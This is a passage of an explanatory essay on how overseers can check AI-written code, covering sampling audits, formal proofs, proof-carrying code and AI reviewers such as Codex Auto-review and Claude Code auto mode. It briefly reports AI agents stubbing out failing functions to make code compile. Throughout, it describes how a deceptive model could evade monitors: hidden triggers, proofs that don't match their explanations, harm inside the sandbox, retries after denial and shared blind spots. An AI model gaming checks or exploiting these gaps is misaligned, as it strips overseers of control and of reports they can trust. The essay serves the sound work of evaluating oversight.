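A board that checks a sample of files has to decide when to stop reading. Election officials have a good way to decide this for ballots, called a *risk-limiting audit*. They draw paper ballots at random and continue until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome.

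One version keeps a running score. Suppose officials announce that Alice beat Bob with 60% of the vote. The auditor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 for each sampled ballot for Alice and by 0.8 for each ballot for Bob, and stops if the score reaches 20. If Alice actually tied or lost, the score doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, which is the audit's risk limit. If Alice really won 60%, the auditor samples about 150 ballots on average, even in an election with millions of votes.

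Close elections require much larger samples. If Alice's announced share were 51%, the same method, with its multipliers adjusted, would take about 15,000 ballots. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) estimates that even a more efficient method would take roughly 16,000 ballots, at a 5% risk limit, to confirm the order of the last two candidates in Tasmania, where the margin was about 0.02% of the ballots. But most elections aren't that close. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) calculates that sampling 1% of ballots would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the 2016 US presidential result in 42 states, assuming the reported margins were right.

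These audits are efficient because it usually takes many wrong ballots to change an election's outcome, and sampling is good at detecting common errors. But a single harmful file can make a software change harmful, so an audit with a 5% risk limit would have to check 4,750 of the 5,000 files, as in the first calculation.

The board can still borrow the stopping rule. It could announce that it will accept the claim "no more than 1% of these files are faulty" after 300 clean files, and that it will read more if it finds a single fault. Setting the rule beforehand stops members from giving up when they are tired or the deadline is close.

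Checking a sample also requires an equivalent of the paper ballots. *RiLACS* (2021) stresses that a trustworthy election starts with a trustworthy paper record of the votes, since a sample from a forged record can't confirm the result. For software, that record is an exact copy of the files that will run, which the author can't change after the sample is drawn.

### Proofs that a few random probes can check

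Sampling is bad at finding a single fault because the fault is in only one place. Computer scientists have found a way to rewrite mathematical proofs so that any fault spreads to many places.

Take a list of 100 numbers and suppose someone changes one. A random check of one number finds the change 1% of the time. Now replace the list with a curve, a polynomial of degree at most 99, that passes through all 100 numbers, and write down its height at 10,000 points. Two different curves of this kind can meet at no more than 99 points. Changing one of the original numbers therefore changes at least 9,901 of the 10,000 heights, and one random check exposes the difference about 99% of the time. (A cheat could also write down heights that fit no such curve, so a checker has to run a separate random test for that.)

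*Probabilistically checkable proofs* build on this idea, but the checker tests whether the parts of one proof fit together, so it doesn't need a correct copy for comparison. According to the PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, anyone with an ordinary formal proof can rewrite it so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, while any supposed proof of a false claim fails at least half the time. After 20 independent rounds, the chance of accepting a false claim is less than one in a million.

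This would be close to ideal for an oversight body. The guarantee holds against an author who is trying to cheat, provided he commits to the proof before he knows which bits the checker will read. It doesn't rely on penalties or anyone's attention.

But the method applies only to formally stated claims, such as "this program never opens a network connection". Nobody can rewrite 5,000 ordinary files so that harm in one of them spreads to all the others, because "none of these files is harmful" isn't a formal claim. Somebody also has to produce the ordinary proof first, which may be very hard. The random probes save only the work of reading the proof, so the checker's computer still has to process the whole claim, including the program it refers to.

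Some cryptocurrency systems use related methods to confirm that another computer carried out a long calculation correctly. These methods can show that a program ran as written, but not whether it is harmful.

### Risk tiers in current practice

Anthropic already combines risk labels with sampling. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, described the process in August 2026 in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. The company divides its code, which is largely written by AI, into tiers by risk. Some entire codebases require strict human approval, while in others AI reviewers can approve changes. Anthropic logs each automated approval with the reasons for it, and people review a risk-weighted sample of those approvals.

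This arrangement makes sense for a company whose faults are mostly honest mistakes that it can repair. Clinton warns that the whole structure degrades if an agent's decisions go unsampled. His team also tries to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers, which is the right way to measure how well they detect concealed harm. But the article doesn't give the results of those attempts, the sampling rate, how the weights work, how often people overturn a sampled approval, or how many faults have got through.

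The closest figure concerns past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Clinton estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Other safeguards might have stopped some of the rest. The estimate covers only bugs that caused an incident somebody noticed.

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a more formal system for banks and other regulated businesses. It sorts each coding task by whether it affects a function that regulators consider strategic, how close it is to customers, whether the business can undo it, and how sensitive the data are. There are three levels of oversight:

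- For strategic functions such as credit approval, a person approves the plan before the agent writes any code, and approves the result before it goes live.
- For most code that affects customers, the agent works alone but a person approves the release.
- For internal tools, the code goes live automatically, and people step in only if monitoring raises an alarm.

Kang expects 60–80% of tasks to fall into the automatic tier. The design is meant to send uncertain cases to the strictest tier, though he accepts that confident but wrong labels will misclassify some tasks. The printed procedure can also keep uncertain cases out of the strictest tier, because it assigns customer-facing code to the middle tier before checking label confidence.

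A type of task can move to a lighter tier after at least 20 consecutive clean releases, if there have been no anomalies, reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% of changes, and the compliance department agrees. Twenty clean releases are weak evidence, though. By the sampling formula, if one release in 20 were faulty, there would still be a 36% chance of 20 clean ones in a row, and such a run rules out only fault rates above about 14% with 95% confidence. A release also counts as clean if its fault hasn't surfaced, so hiding harm well would help its author get lighter oversight.

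Kang estimates, from assumed task shares and speeds, that the system would preserve 84–97% of the speed of unsupervised AI coding. The system had not been deployed, so the paper has no data on faults that went undetected.

Collecting such data would take a lot of reading. If one in a thousand automated approvals let a serious fault through, people would have to review about 3,000 approvals for a 95% chance of reading at least one of these. If they recognised only 39% of the faults they read, they would have to review about 7,700 for the same chance of recognising one.

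## Tests and machine-checked proofs

A sample leaves most of the files unread. A computer can examine all 5,000, but somebody first has to tell it what to look for. One way is to write tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Tests only establish how the program behaves on those inputs. Another way is to write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do, and have a computer check a proof that the program meets it in every case, under stated assumptions.

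### A sorting function that loses numbers

Suppose an AI system writes a function to sort numbers in ascending order, and a programmer tests it on three lists. It turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, leaves an empty list empty, and returns a lone 5 unchanged. All three tests pass, but the function also removes repeated numbers, so it would turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2. If the list held payments and two customers had paid the same amount, the function would delete one of their payments from the list.

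A fourth test would expose this fault, but no practical number of tests covers every input. Even a list of two 64-bit numbers can take about 3 × 10³⁸ forms. Programmers can catch more faults by having a computer generate random lists, which would soon include a repeat if the numbers came from a small range. But if a function sorted correctly except when the first number was 7,304,118,552,960,143, and did something harmful in that case, random lists would almost certainly miss it. Such a condition is very unlikely to appear by accident, but it is an obvious choice for someone hiding harmful behavior.

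A proof can cover every list because it is based on how the program works rather than on the results of running it. For example, one method sorts a list by setting aside the first number, sorting the rest the same way, and then inserting the first number where it belongs. An empty list is already in order, and inserting a number in the right place keeps an ordered list in order. So the method works for a list of one number, therefore for a list of two, and so on for every length. In a formal proof, someone writes these steps in a language a computer can read, and a program called a proof checker accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

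The specification can still be wrong. For example, a specification for sorting might require only that each number in the result be at least as large as the one before it. The function that drops repeats satisfies this, and so does a function that always returns an empty list. A checker would correctly accept a proof that either one meets the specification. To rule out both functions, the specification must also require that the result contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

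Even then, the specification covers only the list the function returns. A function that sorts correctly but also sends a copy of the list to an outsider would pass, unless the specification also forbids sending anything.

### What Bun's tests covered

The port of Bun was close to an ideal case for testing. Sumner was translating 535,496 lines of working Zig, and the team had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. Before he merged the change, all of the suite's roughly one million checks passed on every operating system. He also reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, which an agent could do to make the suite pass. Earlier in the job, when he wanted the code to compile, copies of Claude replaced the functions that failed with empty stand-ins until he changed their instructions.

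The result is strong evidence that the new version did what the old one did wherever the team had thought to check. Most of the 19 known regressions were in behavior the team had not thought to check. For example, the old version could track 8.4 million file names, but a temporary value that nobody had replaced lowered the new version's limit to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Another regression crashed the program on a certain kind of text when the text had an odd number of bytes.

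By Sumner's count, the Rust version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, so a program could be tested with this suite for years and still contain more than a hundred bugs. Since the merge, the team has run the parts of Bun that read code and data on 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 fixes.

Ordinary use is also a test. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found traces of it in his own copy. Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed the switch. This is good evidence against common errors, but it doesn't show whether the code contains a hidden trigger that nobody has set off.

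*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that engineers of critical systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands, which testing alone can't establish. By the sampling formula, 95% confidence in that rate would take about three billion tests without a failure, each drawn at random from the situations the system will meet. Bun's programmers chose their tests by hand, so the million passes can't be used to estimate its failure rate.

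For one kind of fault, the port did add something close to a proof. The Rust compiler rejects ordinary code that could make certain memory errors, such as using memory after giving it up, and this check covers every possible run of the program. Programmers can mark a block of code "unsafe", for instance to call something written in another language, but they must then avoid these errors themselves. When Sumner wrote, about 27,000 of Bun's roughly 780,000 lines of Rust were in such blocks. A reader worried only about these errors could therefore start with 90 hours of reading instead of 2,600. She would need somewhat more, because an unsafe block may depend on the code around it. The compiler's checks would not help her find a file that sends passwords to an outsider, because such a file can use memory correctly.

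### Code that arrives with its proof

In the 1990s, the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee worked out how a computer could safely run code from a stranger. Their method, *proof-carrying code*, gives the hard work to the stranger:

1. The overseer publishes a specification.
2. The producer writes the code, finds a proof that it meets the specification, and hands over both.
3. The overseer's computer works out, from the code itself, what would have to be true for the code to meet the specification.
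4. A small trusted program checks that the proof establishes exactly that. If it doesn't, the code never runs.

Rice's theorem is no obstacle here, because the overseer refuses code that comes without a valid proof. She doesn't need to trust the producer or know how he found the proof. If somebody tampers with the code in transit, either the check fails or the altered code still meets the specification. An AI system could try a thousand proofs before one worked, and the failed attempts would take none of the overseer's time.

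This lets the board of five read the specification instead of the code. At 300 lines an hour, each member would read a 500-line specification in an hour and 40 minutes. Formal specifications are dense, but even at a tenth of that speed, each member would finish in about 17 hours, compared with ten months for the code. The every-member rule becomes feasible if it applies to the specification.

Members could also write the specification themselves, before the code exists, so that the AI system doesn't choose the wording. They could then test the specification by thinking up bad programs, like the sorter that returns an empty list, and checking whether it excludes them.

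Two proofs would deal with both versions of the board's harmful file. A proof that no data leave the company's computers except to listed addresses would rule out the theft of passwords wherever the author hid it, unless the thief controls a listed address. A proof that the program deletes a customer record only when an authorised employee has asked for that deletion would rule out the accidental deletions, and nobody would have to guess the rare combination of settings that causes them. But the members still have to think of protecting passwords and customer records, because the program may do anything they forgot to forbid.

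The 500-line specification is realistic only as a list of prohibitions, because describing everything a program should do takes far more lines. The best-known verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers in Australia proved correct in 2009. It had about 8,700 lines of C, and its main specification had about 4,900. At the same proportion, a 500,000-line change would need a specification of some 280,000 lines. At the slower reading speed, each member would need about 9,300 hours to read it, more than five times as long as for the code itself.

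### Whether AI systems can write the proofs

The proof of seL4 is about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. The effort required kept formal verification out of most software, but it is falling quickly.

*A benchmark for vericoding*, published by Bursuc and colleagues in September 2025, contains 12,504 specifications in three programming languages. For each specification, a model has to write a program and a proof that the program meets it. Models available at the time succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself. Most of the programs were short, and the scores are more than a year old. The model mentioned earlier, which was trained against an exact checker, later reached 93.5% on a different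 test.

Mathematics gives a better idea of the current scale of machine-checked proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a swarm of agents had spent 11 days writing a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to about 13 million lines. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, experts agreed that the proof worked, and by November Anthropic could do it again in 30 hours. In May, Meta had claimed to formalise 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result contained many errors. Machine checking can also find errors that careful readers missed. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, it reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

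Good specifications may be harder for AI systems to write than good proofs, and they are certainly harder to check. In Verina, a 2025 benchmark, the best model wrote correct code for 61% of tasks, an adequate specification for 51% and a valid proof for under 4%. These figures are surely out of date, but the researchers could score the specifications only because they already had correct ones for comparison. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid without such a reference, while no comparable tool exists for checking that a specification captures what people meant.

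### Proofs that passed, and what they proved

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results by an AI model. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that each came with a proof in Lean, and OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had tackled about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), or about a third according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

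OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more. It attributed the discovery to an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, though Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A proof checker is good at catching this kind of error, because the step after a wrong sign no longer follows.

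Human checking has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and one had been formally verified. One of the most prominent results in the release, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was still unchecked in late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The number theorist Dongryul Kim, whose work the result simplifies, said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

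Even when a result passes a machine check, the written argument may be wrong, because the checked code may not match it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion. The model took about 88 hours to find it, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the Lean code with the written paper and found that the two don't match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives an example where the written paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves.

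Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This mismatch is mostly a nuisance for mathematicians, but it would be worse for an oversight body, because an AI system could submit a valid proof of one claim with a readable explanation of another. Members who read only the explanation would then approve a claim that nobody had proved.

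The next dispute was about the statement itself. In October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic's blog post, argues that the released Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. This is one critic's reading, but if he is right, the announcement could be misleading even if every step of the proof is valid, much as with the sorter that returns an empty list.

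Formal proof seems to work much better when everyone already agrees on the statement to be proved. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The code had 17 million lines, and within days colleagues had cut it to about 76,000. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), independent checks of the shorter version found no errors, although a 265-page account for human readers is still incomplete. The hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and mathematicians have studied its statement for more than a century. But an oversight body checking a new program would have to write its own specification, probably in a few weeks.

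### The checker, the compiler and the outside world

Proof checkers are usually small enough for people to examine, and several programmers can write them independently, so comparing their results would probably reveal an error in one. Adding an unproved assumption is an easier way to cheat than exploiting such an error. In Lean, an author can mark an unfinished step with "sorry", and the file still compiles, though with a warning. The author can also add an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and a board should always ask for that list.

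Every proof about software also rests on assumptions about what surrounds the software, such as that the disk returns what the program stored on it. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that each run across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Most were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools. They found none in the parts that the proofs covered. A hostile author would also put faults outside those parts.

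Larger systems can fail even if every part meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many of the worst failures, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, come from unanticipated interactions between components that were working as required.

People who read code also depend on the compiler, which translates that code into the program that runs. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler can secretly alter the programs it translates. He first changed a compiler so that it added a secret password of his own whenever it translated the program that checks passwords. Then he changed it again so that whenever it translated a new copy of the compiler, it added both changes to that copy. He could then delete the changes from the compiler's source code, and every later copy of the compiler would still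 contain them.

This result is a problem for the every-member rule, because all five members could read and perfectly understand every line of the password program and the compiler and still find nothing wrong.

One remedy is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues built with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. When Yang and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers on random programs, they found hundreds of bugs in the others but no wrong translations by the verified part of CompCert. David A. Wheeler developed a check specifically for Thompson's attack. An overseer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. She compares the final result with what the suspect compiler produces from that source code. If the process is repeatable,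 the two should be identical when the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, but they could also be identical if both compilers carry the same trick.

### Guaranteed safe AI

All of these proofs are about programs or mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes to extend the method to AI systems that act in the physical world. The proposal has three parts:

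- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a **safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

The best case for this programme starts with the fact that nobody has to understand the neural network or judge its intentions. An AI system that controls a power grid could submit a small control program with a proof about that program, and the proof would be just as good if the system were trying to deceive its overseers. AI systems could do most of the work of building the world model and finding the proof. People would concentrate on the model and the specification, which they could study for months and reuse for many decisions. The model doesn't have to cover everything, since a grid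 controller needs only a model of the grid. After a year in which AI systems wrote proofs millions of lines long, it is also much harder to object that the proofs would be impractical to produce.

The main objection is that the harms people care about most are hard to specify. Programmers can exactly define a rule against deleting customer records, because it concerns data in a computer, but they can't do the same for "Don't manipulate anyone." Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a far better model of living cells than any biologist has. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs about AI systems in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of what those systems do, and only over short periods. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They would rather put simpler,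 conventionally engineered safeguards around an AI system than try to guarantee the system itself.

Supporters reply that a guarantee can be probabilistic. The world model can include uncertainty, and the proof can show that the probability of harm is below a limit such as one in a million. Where several explanations fit the evidence, the verifier can use a pessimistic one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) develops a version of this idea that judges an action by cautious but plausible hypotheses about the world. Engineers can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and hand control to a simple backup when the two diverge.

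This is a good reply to the complaint that people can't predict the world exactly. It works less well if the model leaves something out altogether, because the proven limit holds only within the model:

*Chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the model is right + chance that the model is wrong*

Suppose the proof limits the chance of harm within the model to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The total limit is then about 1%, and a better proof would hardly change it. The 1% estimate has to come from tests and expert judgement, which can't support a figure as low as one in a billion. A system looking for a way around its overseers would search for actions whose harm the model omits, so the gaps would matter more than their size suggests. The backup controller helps if the harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice the divergence from the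 model.

The approach is therefore most convincing for systems that people can already model reliably, such as computer memory, a bank's ledger or the flow of current in a grid. With 500 lines of specification, the board could stop a program from sending data to an unlisted address, but it would find it much harder to stop the program from sending a listed employee a message that persuades her to add an address to the list.

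## AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer (an AI model that examines another system's code or proposed actions) doesn't need a specification, whereas a proof does. It can check all 5,000 of the board's files and flag anything that looks wrong, including a harm that no member thought to forbid. But its judgements aren't guaranteed to be correct, so the board has to know how often they are.

Some AI reviewers comment on a change and leave the decision to a person, who may still catch a fault the reviewer missed. Others approve or block changes in the person's place, so any fault they miss takes effect.

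### Comments for a human approver

OpenAI built an early reviewer that writes comments to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes the training of this reviewer, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded the changes. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the training rewarded CriticGPT for writing the kind they preferred. Because the contractors knew of at least one real bug in each altered piece, they could tell whether a critique had found it.

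For comparison, other contractors from the same pool reviewed code themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that people wrote fewer comments. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

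When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments but less often added them. So they mostly removed false alarms, and would usually not have caught a fault that CriticGPT had missed.

CriticGPT reviewed a single question and answer. OpenAI's later code reviewer, built into its coding agent Codex, can search a project's repository (all its files) and run the code. Trębacz and colleagues report that when GPT-5 was limited to the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms.

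They want the reviewer to post a comment only if its expected value is positive:

*Value of a comment = chance it is correct × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose a correct comment saves five hours of work, any comment takes half an hour to check, and a false alarm wastes a further hour. A comment is then worth posting if it has more than a 25% chance of being correct. OpenAI chose to detect fewer problems so that a larger share of the comments would be correct, because developers stop using a tool that is slow or raises too many false alarms.

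That is probably right for everyday programming, but the same formula gives a very different answer for an oversight body. If missing the fault would lose people 1,000 hours, a comment is worth posting even when it has a 1 in 600 chance of being correct. Developers can set OpenAI's reviewer to report only the most critical problems, everything it suspects, or something in between, so a board could ask for every suspected problem, but it would then need people to check them.

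Pull request authors change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The rate is 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on code written by the same underlying model. But these rates cover only the comments the reviewer made. If it missed a kind of fault that the model also tends to write, it would post no comment, and the rate wouldn't change.

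At Anthropic, several AI reviewers, each with a narrow speciality, examine every pull request. Clinton reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments has grown from 16% to 54% as the company gained confidence in the findings, which it did by making the reviewers write a proof that each finding is valid. This increase is weak evidence about what the reviewers miss, since more comments could also mean more faulty code. More informatively, he estimates that the automated checks would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents.

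Requiring a proof also makes it easier to tell whether a comment is right, which can be surprisingly hard. In a talk in November 2025, Trębacz said she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found only after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. Leike and Christiano argued that judging a reported bug is much easier than finding it. Even if that is true on average, a board member could easily dismiss a correct warning about code she didn't write.

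### Approval in the person's place

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which replaces most of Codex's permission prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The agent works freely inside a sandbox but needs approval to act outside it. A separate AI agent decides whether to approve the action after considering what the user wanted, the security policy and the action's likely effects.

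In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

Nobody reports how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. OpenAI tested detection separately, on synthetic cases of "overeager" actions, where an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user wanted, for example by moving data or deleting something permanently. Auto-review denied 90.3% of these. At that rate, about one in ten such actions would pass, and the chance that at least one of ten passes is 64%. If the same rate held in the sample and all seven denials were correct, Auto-review would have let through less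 than one harmful request on average. That would be a good result for ordinary work, but the estimate depends on the synthetic cases resembling real ones.

Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This suggests it raises few false alarms, but it is weak evidence of safety because users approve nearly everything.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review shouldn't count as protection against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

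Claude Code's equivalent is auto mode, the automated check that blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it objects, the same model reasons through the case and makes the final decision. The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through some harmful actions that the first would have stopped:

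| | Harmless real actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An oversight body might prefer the fast filter alone, since it can tolerate more false alarms than a programmer who wants to finish a task. The 17% comes from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. Anthropic writes that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

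After a denial, the agent can try another approach. Users usually want it to, but this also gives a harmful plan several chances to be approved. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of approval, at least one would be approved 43% of the time. Auto mode therefore asks the user to step in after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and Auto-review stops the agent after repeated denials.

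These approvers are no longer experimental. By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Production data and outside tests

Anthropic compared flagged real sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of automated sessions and 6.3% of manual ones, which favours auto mode. It reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested.

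But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, serious harm would have appeared in about 0.06% of all manual sessions and 0.07% of all automated ones, and the advantage would have vanished. The AI model that graded the harm may also share blind spots with the classifier, and so miss some of the harm that the classifier let through. The comparison is still useful because it concerns real work, but it isn't conclusive.

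Outsiders have also tested auto mode, some of them at Anthropic's invitation. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This suggests that the improvement extends beyond the attacks Anthropic already knew about.

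Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a web page. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

The zero is weaker evidence for the reviewer than it sounds, because even without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. OpenAI's figures are better evidence of what a reviewer adds. Without Auto-review, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so the reviewer seems to have prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI's own synthetic test had put detection of prompt injection at 99.3%. The two tests measure different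 things, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, but an overseer would be unwise to rely on the higher figure. Willison has asked for more independent confirmation of the zero.

The first fully independent test was much less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code on tasks that were deliberately unclear about what the user had authorised. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, the system as a whole had a miss rate of 81% across 253 actions that changed something. The main reason was that many of the actions were file edits, which never reached the classifier.

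Ambiguous tasks are harder than typical ones, and Anthropic has improved the classifier since April, so 81% isn't a fair estimate of how auto mode performs today. But the test exposes a gap in the published detection rates, which cover only what the reviewer examines:

*Overall detection rate = share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer × share of those that it catches*

If 60% of harmful actions reached a classifier that caught 83% of those it saw, the system would catch about half of all harmful actions. Anthropic exempts edits to files inside the user's project from classifier review because the user can inspect and undo them later. That is sensible for a programmer, but those edits are the code that an oversight body would have to approve.

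### Approving whole changes to code

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how well current models judge whether to approve code. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed the same 90 changes to Django, a framework for building websites, at low, medium and high effort. The models could read the whole repository and write and run their own tests. By the researchers' labels, 55 of the changes were wrong, although all 90 had passed the tests that came with the task.

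Opus 5.5, the most expensive of the three models, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. Haiku 5.5, the cheapest, accepted 78% and 51%. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected about 9% of the correct changes.

The labels are open to dispute, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the change got wrong. Without those cases, the experiment no longer shows that more effort helps. Shen and Zhang also work for a company that makes an AI review gate, although their results do little to promote such a product.

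The 45% is far worse than the miss rates for dangerous commands, which isn't surprising. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous to anyone who understands it, but a reviewer can reject a wrong change that has passed its tests only by working out what the code should have done.

Suppose the board checked its 5,000 files with an AI reviewer that caught 55% of harmful files and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless ones. At the price of the Opus reviews, about nine cents each, this would cost about $430. The reviewer would flag about 450 harmless files, and a member could read everything it flagged in about 150 hours, instead of the 1,670 needed to read every file. But there would be a 45% chance that the reviewer missed the harmful file. The board would do only slightly better if it read the flagged files first and then a random sample of the rest.

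### Shared blind spots

AI reviews are cheap, so adding a second AI reviewer is easy, but how much it helps depends on how often both reviewers miss the same items. If each misses 11% of harmful items, as auto mode did in the experiment with testers, and their errors are independent, only 1.2% of harmful items will get past both. If they always miss the same items, that figure stays at 11%.

The main objection to relying on AI reviewers is that a reviewer may make the same errors as the model that wrote the code. Developers train language models by similar methods on much of the same text, so the models' errors are probably not independent.

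Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will agree often just by being right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance. The simplest version of their measure is:

*Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)*

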